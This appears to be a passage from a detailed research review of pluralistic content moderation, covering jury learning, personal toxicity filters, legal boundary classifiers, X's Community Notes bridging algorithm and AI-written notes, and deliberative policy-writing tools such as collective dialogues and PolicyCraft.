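Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. They measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the 0–4 scale, so lower is better:

| Prediction | Standard classifier | Group data only | Full jury learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Average rating of a ten-person jury | 0.41 | not tested | 0.27 |

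The standard classifier gives one answer per comment, regardless of who is reading it. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62, respectively, for the jury model.

Group data alone produced less than a third of the improvement for individuals, so most of the gain came from people's own past ratings. The researchers did not test a model with individual records but no group data, so their result is compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add little once a model has someone's own labels.

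For the second row, the team used 550 comments that ten people had rated and treated those ten as the jury. Errors are smaller for juries because mistakes about individual jurors partly cancel out, but an average error of 0.27 is still large for a comment whose score is close to the threshold.

### The juries that moderators chose

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit. Each saw sample comments from "YourPlatform", a hypothetical social network, and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and politics. Two moderators used the option "other" to mean "anyone", so the analysis excludes their juries and covers the remaining 16.

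The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people, who were very rare in the dataset, was 31.5 times as high. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not change significantly. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

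A comment counted as toxic if its average score was 1 ("slightly toxic") or more. On average, the chosen juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mainly on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, and 37% of the time about the others.

The choice of jurors may not account for the whole 14%. The study compared two different models, and the jury model predicted people's ratings more accurately, so some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that mirrored the dataset. Testing such a jury would separate the two effects. The study shows that moderators choose different juries when they have the option. But the platform was hypothetical and no community had to live with the decisions, so the study can't show that community members would be happier with the results.

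### How many seats would change the verdict?

A person whose post comes down might want to know whether a slightly different jury would have kept it up. Jury learning can answer this with a counterfactual jury, the smallest change to the seats that reverses the verdict. The software minimises

Σ (original seats for a group − new seats for that group)²

while keeping twelve jurors and moving the average to the other side of the threshold.

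Suppose members of group A would give a comment 1.4 on average and members of group B 0.7, and a mean above 1 counts as toxic. The current jury has four people from A and eight from B:

- Four A and eight B: (4 × 1.4 + 8 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.93, not toxic
- Five A and seven B: (5 × 1.4 + 7 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.99, not toxic
- Six A and six B: (6 × 1.4 + 6 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.05, toxic

Two seats must therefore change. Whoever chose a split of four and eight instead of six and six decided this case, and would need a reason for doing so.

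However, the two juries' averages differ by only 0.12, less than half the model's average error for a jury, so an ordinary prediction error could have reversed the verdict even with the same jurors. If group A's mean were 1.05, reversing the verdict would take eleven jurors from group A, and the decision would depend much less on how the platform had divided the seats.

### Who should choose the jurors?

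The most obvious objection to jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues accept, is that it gives power to whoever chooses the jurors. A platform could leave out a group that a rule affects, and a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A company might also blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. Gordon and colleagues propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out other compositions. Stakeholders could then challenge a selection, as lawyers in the United States can challenge the exclusion of jurors on impermissible grounds.

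Publishing the jury's makeup would improve on majority vote, where outsiders rarely learn who the raters were. But people who object to a jury would still have no power to change it. The problem may be smaller in a single forum. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator reserves eight of the twelve seats for parents. Few members would probably dispute that choice. A global platform has no such shared purpose to guide the choice of jurors.

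Giving each group seats in proportion to its population may not protect everyone equally, even though it seems neutral. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated moderation with the 2021 survey data, which also records whether each person thought a comment should be removed. They drew teams of 20 raters and, for each comment, let one randomly chosen member who had rated it decide whether to remove it. They then calculated how much less toxic the remaining comments were to each group, and repeated the process 2,000 times for each mix of moderators.

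The reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12% as men's share of the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%. When the team matched the US population, Black users had a smaller reduction than any other racial group, and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users had a smaller reduction than other users. LGB users matched other users only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators made the decision. Under the same majority rule, Black users matched White users only when about 60% of the moderators were Black.

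The basic simulation may exaggerate how much people benefit from moderators like themselves. Each comment has only about five ratings, so an LGB moderator who removes a comment may be the only LGB person who rated it. That moderator's own opinion could then also be used to measure how LGB users benefit. The majority-of-five version should be less affected because it uses predicted decisions for moderators who had not rated a comment. It showed the same pattern.

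The measure also leaves out the harm to people whose posts the platform removes. Giving LGB people 70% of the seats might equalise protection by this measure, but everyone else could reasonably object to having so little say. A platform has to choose between giving people an equal say and equal protection. Gordon and colleagues present jury learning as a fair procedure but do not claim it guarantees fair outcomes.

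### Disagreement within a group

Another objection is that giving a group a seat assumes its members can speak for one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on reclaimed slurs. They recruited 21 people from the targeted groups. Six judged 100 posts containing an anti-gay slur, six judged 100 containing an anti-Black slur, and nine judged 100 containing an insult aimed at women. Participants decided whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the targeted group and then that the author did not.

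The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Fleiss' kappa does. For authors who belonged to the group, alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20. For authors outside the group, it was about 0.25 for the anti-gay slur and the insult aimed at women, and −0.06 for the anti-Black slur. The negative figure could be misleading, because if nearly everyone wanted nearly every such post reported, a few dissenting answers could push alpha below zero despite broad agreement.

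Interviews with seven of the raters suggest some reasons for disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they thought mainly cisgender gay men had reclaimed it. Either this person or a gay man who uses the word with friends could fill a seat marked "LGBTQ+", even though they might judge the slur differently.

The raters had no training and saw posts without their context, so part of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguity rather than different values. They also came from networks for AI researchers, who are not very typical of their communities. Still, if these fairly similar people disagree this much, one or two jurors are unlikely to represent a whole group.

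Jury learning partly answers this objection because it predicts each individual's judgement, and its interface shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group. Redrawing the jury 100 times also reduces the effect of any one person. But the final median doesn't show whether a group is divided, and demographic labels may be the wrong way to define the jury's seats. For a reclaimed slur, it might be better to balance people who use the word with people who never would, if the platform has asked its raters whether they use it.

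Some of the missing information is about the author, and no choice of jurors can supply it. Chance and colleagues compared their raters' answers with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier. For the anti-Black slur, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of raters who wanted a post reported was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. In effect, the classifier scores every use of the word as if an outsider had written it. The researchers still oppose having software guess authors' identities, because that would support surveillance.

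### Predicted votes and real juries

The people on a predicted jury have never read the comment or agreed to judge it. They answered a survey that paid $1 and typically took 13 minutes. The survey asked separately how toxic a comment was and whether it should be removed, and the model predicts only the toxicity ratings. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people are more lenient when they know they are applying a rule, so predicted jurors might be harsher than the same people on a real jury. Jurors could also lose some privacy, since a detailed model of someone's opinions and traits might help identify them. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters about this when collecting new data.

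In reply, Gordon told Stanford HAI that people can't review everything posted online, so moderators have to rely on machine learning. A classifier trained on majority labels also uses raters' opinions without asking them about each comment, and it represents many raters less accurately. A platform could reduce the problem by asking raters for permission to use their predicted votes and regularly checking the predictions against real juries' votes on some comments.

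Real juries can reach very different decisions from moderators. Micek and Solovey (2024) studied how digital jury moderation affects polarization in US political communities. They recruited politically engaged Reddit users and put them in liberal or conservative juries of two to five people. Each side judged 105 borderline political posts and the comments on them. Jurors discussed each case by text chat for up to six minutes and could act only if they were unanimous. Nineteen liberals and 12 conservatives completed the study's two sessions.

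The liberal juries removed 6 posts and the conservative juries removed 2, while Reddit's own moderators had removed 76 and 72 from the same collections. Most jury verdicts were unanimous, and over 90% of those put the post or comment in the "OK" range for toxicity. The unanimity rule also favoured leaving posts up, because a divided jury took no action, but it was not the main reason for the difference. The juries also worked from a general description of toxic content, while Reddit's moderators enforce the rules of particular forums, and eight jurors asked for clearer rules.

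Discussion can change votes in ways that a model of separate individuals won't predict. One juror reported feeling pressure to rate posts as harmless after learning that the others counted only physical danger as harm. The decision rule also matters, because the same twelve people could keep a post up in one system and take it down in another. One objector can prevent removal if the vote must be unanimous, but a few very high scores can cause removal if the system averages predicted ratings.

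Jurors on both sides generally considered the process fair. Conservatives appeared less willing to accept it as a legitimate use of a platform's power, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 24 people spent two weeks reading posts filtered by either the juries or Reddit's moderators, and the two groups of readers did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the posts. With so few readers, the study could have detected only a large difference.

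People who dislike a jury's verdict may not accept it just because a jury reached it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked users about paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. According to Micek and Solovey, users considered expert panels the most legitimate, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

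Real juries also cost more. Micek and Solovey paid jurors $7.50 in gift cards for each one-hour session, or roughly $2–3 per case in total. A large platform might be able to afford that for selected appeals, but not for all its content.

### Letting people choose for themselves

A platform can avoid some of these disputes by letting people decide what they see. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) criticises centralised moderation for assuming that one definition of harm can apply to everyone. The simplest alternative is a personal threshold, which hides comments that score above a toxicity level the user has chosen.

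Kumar and colleagues tested this by comparing Perspective's scores with whether participants personally wanted to see each comment. The best single threshold for everyone was right only 37% of the time. Using the best threshold for each person raised average accuracy to 68%. They describe this gain of 31 percentage points as an 86% improvement, measured relative to the shared threshold's accuracy.

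Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. The paper's introduction gives an improvement of 22% over the same shared threshold, but its detailed results range from a slight loss with thresholds set by race to a gain of 20.6% with thresholds set by age. Setting them by politics or LGBTQ+ identity made no difference.

The 86% is also high largely because the baseline was weak. The researchers chose thresholds by F1, which rewards catching unwanted comments, and the shared threshold hid far too many comments. Its accuracy and precision imply that a filter that hid nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time, not far below the 68% for personal thresholds. The 68% may be too high, since the researchers appear to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 or so comments.

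Changing the threshold makes a filter stricter or looser, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks comments. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. It gave only 0.48 to an insult against Republican politicians that participants rated 0.75 on the same scale. A threshold low enough to hide the insult would therefore hide the compliment too.

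Newer systems try to learn what each person objects to. The one described in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate thresholds for ten features, including insults, violence and dehumanising language. Several language model agents score a post, and the system predicts whether the user would want to see it. The researchers report accuracy up to 32% better than that of systems without personal settings.

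The system adjusts a user's thresholds whenever they flag a post. If a new user's threshold for violence is 0.6 and they flag a post that scores 0.4, the threshold moves about 30% of the way towards 0.4, to 0.54. After 100 rated posts, each flag moves it only 10% of the way. Flags don't record which feature caused offence, so under the published rule, flagging an insult with no violent content also lowers the threshold for violence. The filter could therefore become stricter about things the user never minded.

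Users need to be able to correct such mistakes. Participants in *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of personal moderation on Instagram, wanted to change the filter's decisions and allow individual comments through. Settings that filter particular words can also be a problem. Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to one for the anti-Black slur because it would also hide reclaimed uses from Black people who welcome them.

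### Legal limits on personal settings

Personal settings work best when a post affects only the person reading it. Hiding a threat from its target doesn't stop anyone else from reading or acting on it, and some speech is illegal even if its readers don't mind. In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a personalised model would let such speech through.

They used the 2021 survey data to train a model with a separate output for each rater, like the one Davani and colleagues designed. They also identified 155 very lenient raters, about 4% of the total, who had rated more than half of their comments harmless when most other raters had not. The researchers then tested the model on HateCheck, using its examples of explicit hate as a stand-in for speech that is illegal in the European Union.

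A model trained on majority labels missed about 6% of the hateful examples. The personalised model missed 16% on average, and 58% when predicting for the lenient raters. But it predicted raters' own labels better, with a macro F1 of 0.746 against 0.690. So it worked as its designers intended, which for lenient users meant letting through explicit hate.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often a personalised filter would break the law. HateCheck includes hate against women, gay people and disabled people, while the EU definition the paper quotes covers only race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin, though national laws may be broader. Some of the lenient raters may also have clicked "not at all toxic" just to finish quickly, and the model would treat those ratings as real tolerance for hate.

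As a remedy, Moscato and colleagues propose a boundary classifier that applies the same minimum standard to everyone. They gave GPT-4o-mini the legal definition and asked whether each post violated it and how confident it was. If the classifier finds a violation with high enough confidence, it hides the post even if a personal model would have let it through. It can't release a post that the personal model has hidden.

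The boundary classifier caught 99.6% of HateCheck's hateful examples. When the researchers let it override the personalised model at 95% confidence, average macro F1 on HateCheck rose by 8 points, and by more than 30 for lenient raters. On the survey comments, the average match with people's preferences changed by less than 1%, but the effect differed between raters. At 85% confidence, overrides improved the match for 17% of raters and worsened it for 16%.

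People still have to decide together where the boundary lies, because no user can opt out of it. The law settles part of the question, but it varies between countries, and many platforms also ban legal speech. Moscato and colleagues warn that a platform could use their method to weaken enforcement by writing a boundary more permissive than the law.

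## Can a system act only on what opposed groups both accept?

Jury learning leaves a platform to choose whose votes count. Bridging avoids some of that choice by favouring content that appeals to people who usually disagree, rather than content with the most votes. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. The post stays up whether or not a note appears.

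### How the algorithm finds agreement

X doesn't need to ask raters about their politics, because the algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The global mean, μ, measures how readily people rate notes as helpful, and the rater term measures how lenient one person is. The two factors represent viewpoints, and their product raises the prediction when the note's slant matches the rater's and lowers it when they differ. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

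The software adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. If a note is popular on only one side, the factors can account for its popularity, so the note term stays low. In practice, the rater factor closely matches raters' politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes negative values as left-leaning and positive values as right-leaning.

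Suppose eight raters from one side and two from the other judge two notes. All ten give note B a score of 0.7, which raters on X can't choose but which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Eight raters | Two raters | Plain average | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A plain average picks note A and bridging picks note B. The formula also picks note B. If the global mean and the rater terms are zero, and the larger side has a factor of +1 and the smaller side −1, then note A's term plus its factor must equal 1, and its term minus its factor must equal 0, so both are 0.5. Note B's term is 0.7 and its factor is 0.

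The real system also uses regularisation, a penalty that pulls the note term towards zero, roughly as if a few extra ratings of 0 had been added. With two such ratings, note B would score 7/12, or 0.58, from ten real ratings and 70/102, or 0.69, from a hundred. A good note that few people have rated can therefore miss the threshold.

In 2025 X's guide to the algorithm set the main threshold for showing a note at a note term of 0.40, while the notes that Li and Bakker studied averaged about 0.25. A note also needs about ten ratings to appear and about five to be judged "not helpful", according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Notes that reach neither verdict keep the status "needs more ratings".

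### What a note does to a post

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,753 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the combination's reposts, likes, replies and views matched the noted post's until its note appeared. After the notes appeared, the noted posts gained 45.7% fewer reposts, 43.5% fewer likes and 14.0% fewer views than their comparisons.

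Over a post's whole life, the reductions were much smaller, at 11.4% for reposts and 5.7% for views. The two repost figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

Posts that earn a note may be more plainly false than the others and might have faded faster anyway. The researchers checked for this by treating each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

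Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method on 237,180 posts and found a larger average drop in later reposts, 61.2%. For the months that both studies cover, Chuai's team estimated drops of 45.6% to 55.2%, closer to the 46.1% in the final version of the Slaughter study, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. An earlier version of Chuai's study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), also found that notes roughly doubled the odds of an author deleting the post.

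Readers also seem to trust notes. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that people trusted notes explaining what was wrong with a post more than generic misinformation flags. That gain came from the explanation, so it doesn't show that readers trust bridging itself. In *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 experiment with claims about homelessness, crowd fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones did.

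More trust in the notes is only good if they are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Official sources on that subject are plentiful, so the figure may be lower for breaking news.

### Most notes never appear

Only about one proposed note in ten becomes visible (10.9% in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*). *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) cites a study of the programme's first four years, in which 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ended up with a visible one, after an average of 26 hours.

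Decisions may have become faster since. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found a median of about six hours to a verdict in data from September 2025 to March 2026. The earlier figure is an average, which gives more weight to very slow cases than a median does, so the two aren't directly comparable. A popular post can still get most of its reposts within six hours.

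A shortage of ratings, which R Street blames for the low share, is only part of the explanation. In X's data for June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had ten or more, and presumably remained undecided because raters were divided or lukewarm. More volunteers wouldn't necessarily change the outcome for those notes.

### How a few raters can block a note

When a note needs approval from both sides, a small group can block it by withholding theirs. If the two raters on the smaller side lower their ratings of note B from 0.7 to 0, the plain average of all ratings falls only to 0.56, but the average of the two sides' averages falls to 0.35.

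The Columbia Journalism Review describes a campaign that may have succeeded in removing a note's "helpful" status. The note, which refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, received that status about three hours after a volunteer proposed the note. Shadow of Ezra, the account behind the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost its status after about a day. Notes can also lose their status through ordinary ratings, so the timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another one urged subscribers to rate notes.

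Getting a false note published should be harder, because campaigners would need accounts that the algorithm places on both sides. They could create such accounts by first imitating the other side's ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which biased raters manipulated the system.

### Notes written by AI and rated by people

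Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI systems that propose notes, while people still do all the rating. R Street counted 24 AI accounts active in the first seven months, which wrote 7.4% of all notes. By June 2026, a single system, X's own Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared.

DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore supplies many of the notes that its users judge.

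Three analyses compare how often AI and human notes appear, and they don't all favour AI:

| Analysis | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on posts chosen by one AI writer | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The notes compared in the first two rows were written on different posts. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged as misleading, where any note has a better chance of appearing. Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes appeared more often, but where a post had both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings against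 22 for the AI's.

To remove that advantage, the researchers compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. Right-leaning raters barely preferred the AI notes, scoring them about 0.01 higher, though Li and Bakker say that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. When the researchers recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. There was no statistically significant difference in how many AI and human notes would have appeared.

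### Training a writer on the ratings

To build the Community Writer, X gave one of its language models extra training on notes that contributors had found helpful. A second model predicts whether drafts will succeed and rejects the weak ones. Once a note is up for rating, a third model tracks how contributors in each of three ranges of the viewpoint scale rate it, and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

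Deleting weak notes saves volunteers' time, and the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings in June. But the software can delete a note after as few as three ratings if its confidence is high enough, so a note could disappear before the people who would have supported it see it.

Li and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2025, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, and the software would calculate the note term from those predicted ratings. Training would reward the model that writes the notes for drafts with a high predicted note term.

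Li and colleagues warn that helpfulness is not the same as accuracy. A writer trained for approval could learn to sound neutral and well sourced while being wrong, and would be rewarded for any kind of error that raters tend to miss. It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Li and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters spot mistakes.

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which its AI model Grok drafts and revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions and found that revision generally improved the notes' scores. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status. They had a median of five raters, and most people who rated a first version didn't return for the second. The revisions incorporated 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those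 that expressed a value judgement. Leaving out most value judgements may suit a factual note, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute about what is offensive.

### Arguing with the note writer

Mohammadi and Yasseri tested whether AI could bring in opposing views before anyone rates a note. They asked 893 people in the United States to write a note on a political post. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then gave each person counterarguments, support or a neutral restatement of the note, and the person revised their note. Another 1,354 people, Democrats and Republicans, rated how helpful the notes were from 0 to 10.

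Writers who received counterarguments used the feedback least, judging by how closely their revised notes resembled it. When writers did use it, raters from both parties were more likely to see an improvement. Among Republican raters, using the feedback was more strongly linked to improvement for counterarguments than for supportive feedback, with model coefficients of 3.8 and 2.2. Among Democratic raters, the two coefficients were almost equal, at about 3.7.

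The researchers assigned the feedback at random, but writers chose whether to use it. People willing to take criticism may simply be better at revising. A note that resembles GPT-4's feedback may also score well because it is better written. A platform would need to know the average effect of counterarguments on everyone who receives them, including those who ignore them. The ratings measured helpfulness, not accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the revised notes were more truthful.

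### When one side rejects a true note

Other platforms have copied the approach. Meta has introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested one. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), contributors to Meta's version must attach a link to each note, and the number of raters a note needs depends on how many of the raters who agree on it usually disagree with each other.

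The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote in the United States since Meta ended professional fact-checking there. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that amateurs behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

The main objection to bridging is that a true note can fail because one side won't accept it. DiResta writes that the claim of rigged elections has become an article of faith in the MAGA movement. A correct note about a voting rumour may therefore need approval from people who believe the rumour. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US election never reached users. Some of those notes probably had too few ratings, so the figure doesn't show how many failed because one side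 rejected them.

X can reasonably defend showing only notes that both sides accept. A note is meant to inform people who might believe the post, and one that they dismiss as partisan may not achieve much. If X shows no note, readers are no worse off than they would have been without the programme. This defence is convincing for a platform that uses notes alongside other measures, but less so if notes have replaced them, because a false claim that one side believes may then go uncorrected.

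Bridging across the largest political divide protects the people on each side, but it can also fail a small group spread across both. Suppose five left-leaning and five right-leaning people judge whether a joke about a religion is harmless. One person on each side belongs to that religion and says no, while everyone else says yes. Because 80% of each side says yes, bridging treats "harmless" as a point of agreement and overrules the two people the joke targets, just as a majority vote would.

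### Would it work for removing posts?

In a removal system, the result depends on whether the platform keeps or removes a post when the two sides disagree, whereas Community Notes can simply show no note. Suppose eight raters want a hateful post removed and two, who share its author's views, want it left up. If each side counts equally, average support for removal is 0.5, as with note A. If removal requires 0.6, the post stays up and the people it attacks are harmed. If the platform instead required both sides to approve of keeping a post, either side could have the other's posts removed by objecting.

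Requiring both groups to agree before content is removed would probably leave nearly everything up. In Micek and Solovey's experiment, the liberal and conservative juries each removed very little when deciding alone, and requiring both to agree could hardly have led to more removals.

Such a system could also remove the wrong posts, because speech that both sides dislike would be the easiest to take down, even if the policy allows it. The Instagram post that reclaimed Arabic slurs might have been voted down, with some raters objecting to its subject and others to its words. Hours would also be much too long to wait for a verdict on a threat or a leaked home address.

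Bridging seems better suited to decisions where doing nothing does little harm. A platform could use it to add a label, or to choose removed posts for a second review when both sides think the removal was a mistake. It could also use bridging to select the clauses of a policy instead of judging individual posts. The studies of Community Notes measured what happens when a platform adds information to a post, so applying their results to any of these uses would require new tests.

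## Can people who disagree write the moderation rules together?

A platform that settles disputes one post at a time faces the same argument whenever a similar post appears. An agreed rule, such as one about reclaimed slurs, can cover thousands of posts, and users can read it and object to it. Some researchers therefore ask people who disagree to write the policy together instead of voting on posts.

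Leaving people out of writing the rules can lead to conflict later. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where volunteer moderators went on strike over a policy on AI-generated content that the company had enforced without consulting them.

*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly for deliberation, in which ordinary people exchange reasons before they decide. A vote adds up the preferences people already have, while a discussion may change them, especially if participants hear from the people a decision would harm most. The paper's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, and defendants about how often it wrongly marks someone as a risk. The paper suggests having people write a proposal together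 instead of voting, but does not test the idea.

The organisers of such a process choose the participants, inform them about the issue and let them respond to one another. Someone then drafts clauses, and the group needs a rule for deciding which to keep. Finally, the policy has to reach the model, either through training or as written instructions. A good discussion achieves little if the draft leaves out its conclusions or nobody applies the policy to the model.

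### From a thousand opinions to a policy

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a full policy-writing process, from first opinions to a final vote, three times with members of the US public. The tests produced guidelines for AI assistants, not social platforms, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. However, the guidelines on wars cover fabricated news, which platforms also moderate.

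Each run had five steps:

- Between 250 and 300 people joined a text discussion, which the researchers call a collective dialogue, on a platform named Remesh. They read background material, answered open questions in their own words and voted on other people's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software used the votes each person did cast to estimate the rest.
- For each question, the software picked out the answers with the broadest support across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned these into clauses and estimated how well the answers justified each one. The organisers chose which clauses to keep.
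- Experts suggested corrections and pointed out gaps. On medical advice, for example, they could add specialist knowledge that most participants lacked.
- A second group of 250 to 300 people reviewed the draft and gave reasons for and against it, and the organisers revised it to address their concerns.
- Another 1,000 people read the final policy, along with the most widely shared arguments on both sides, and voted on each clause and on the whole.

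A run took about two weeks and collected around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes. The costs below cover recruiting participants but not the organisers' time.

| Policy | People recruited | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Support in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
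| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The researchers broke down support by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. At least 72% of Democrats, Republicans and Independents supported each policy, including the one on vaccines.

These figures are high for such divisive subjects, but the researchers had no comparison policy. Voters might have given the same support to guidelines that experts or company staff had written alone. Before voting, they also learned how the policy had been developed, which could have made them more favourable. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. The 63% was for a central clause of the medical policy, under which the assistant should answer general medical questions with research from trusted sources, and not with a diagnosis or treatment advice.

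The evidence that the discussions changed anyone's mind is weak. The share of participants who thought the public had useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions rose after each dialogue in which the researchers asked about this. Support for a policy also rose after people had gone through it clause by clause. Both results suggest that people came to see the exercise more favourably, but not that another person's argument changed anyone's view on vaccines.

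### Arguing over cases

Kuo and colleagues built PolicyCraft, a website where a community debates specific cases and revises its rules to fit them. A case is a short description of something a person might do. Whoever adds a case labels it as allowed, forbidden or ambiguous under the current rule, and others can correct that label. Members then vote on whether the case should be allowed, regardless of the current rule.

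If the rule allows something that most members would forbid, or forbids something that most would allow, the site warns that the rule may need editing. It shows the same warning when the rule is ambiguous but most members agree about the case. When most members are unsure, the site shows no warning, because they need to discuss the case before anyone rewrites the rule.

Suppose a forum bans all slurs, and someone adds the Instagram post about reclaiming Arabic insults as a case. The rule forbids the post but most members would allow it, so they write an exception for people reclaiming a word. Someone then adds a similar post by an author whose background nobody knows, and the members split evenly on whether to allow it. Rewording the rule can't resolve that split, because the members want different outcomes.

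However, PolicyCraft bases its warnings on the majority's judgement. If a slur targets a tenth of the forum's members and everyone else considers it harmless, PolicyCraft will show no warning about a rule that allows the slur.

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft in two university courses, where 68 students wrote rules on using generative AI for coursework. They randomly divided each class between PolicyCraft and a simpler version, in which students could propose, edit and discuss rules but had no tools for working with cases. After drafting for about two days, each group voted on its rules. A rule had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group.

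| Group | Students | Rules proposed | Rules with majority support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, PolicyCraft | 20 | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| Class 1, simpler version | 22 | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Class 2, PolicyCraft | 12 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Class 2, simpler version | 14 | 19 | 7 | 37% |

The percentages make the difference between the two groups in the second class look larger than it was. Both groups wrote almost the same number of well-supported rules, eight and seven, but the group without PolicyCraft also proposed many that failed. In the first class, students who used PolicyCraft wrote twice as many successful rules as those who didn't.

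Working from cases probably contributed to this. Among students using PolicyCraft, 32% of new rules and edits addressed a case that someone else had raised, compared with 19% in the other groups. The PolicyCraft users also found it easier to understand why people disagreed. But the full version included AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the assistants from that of the cases.

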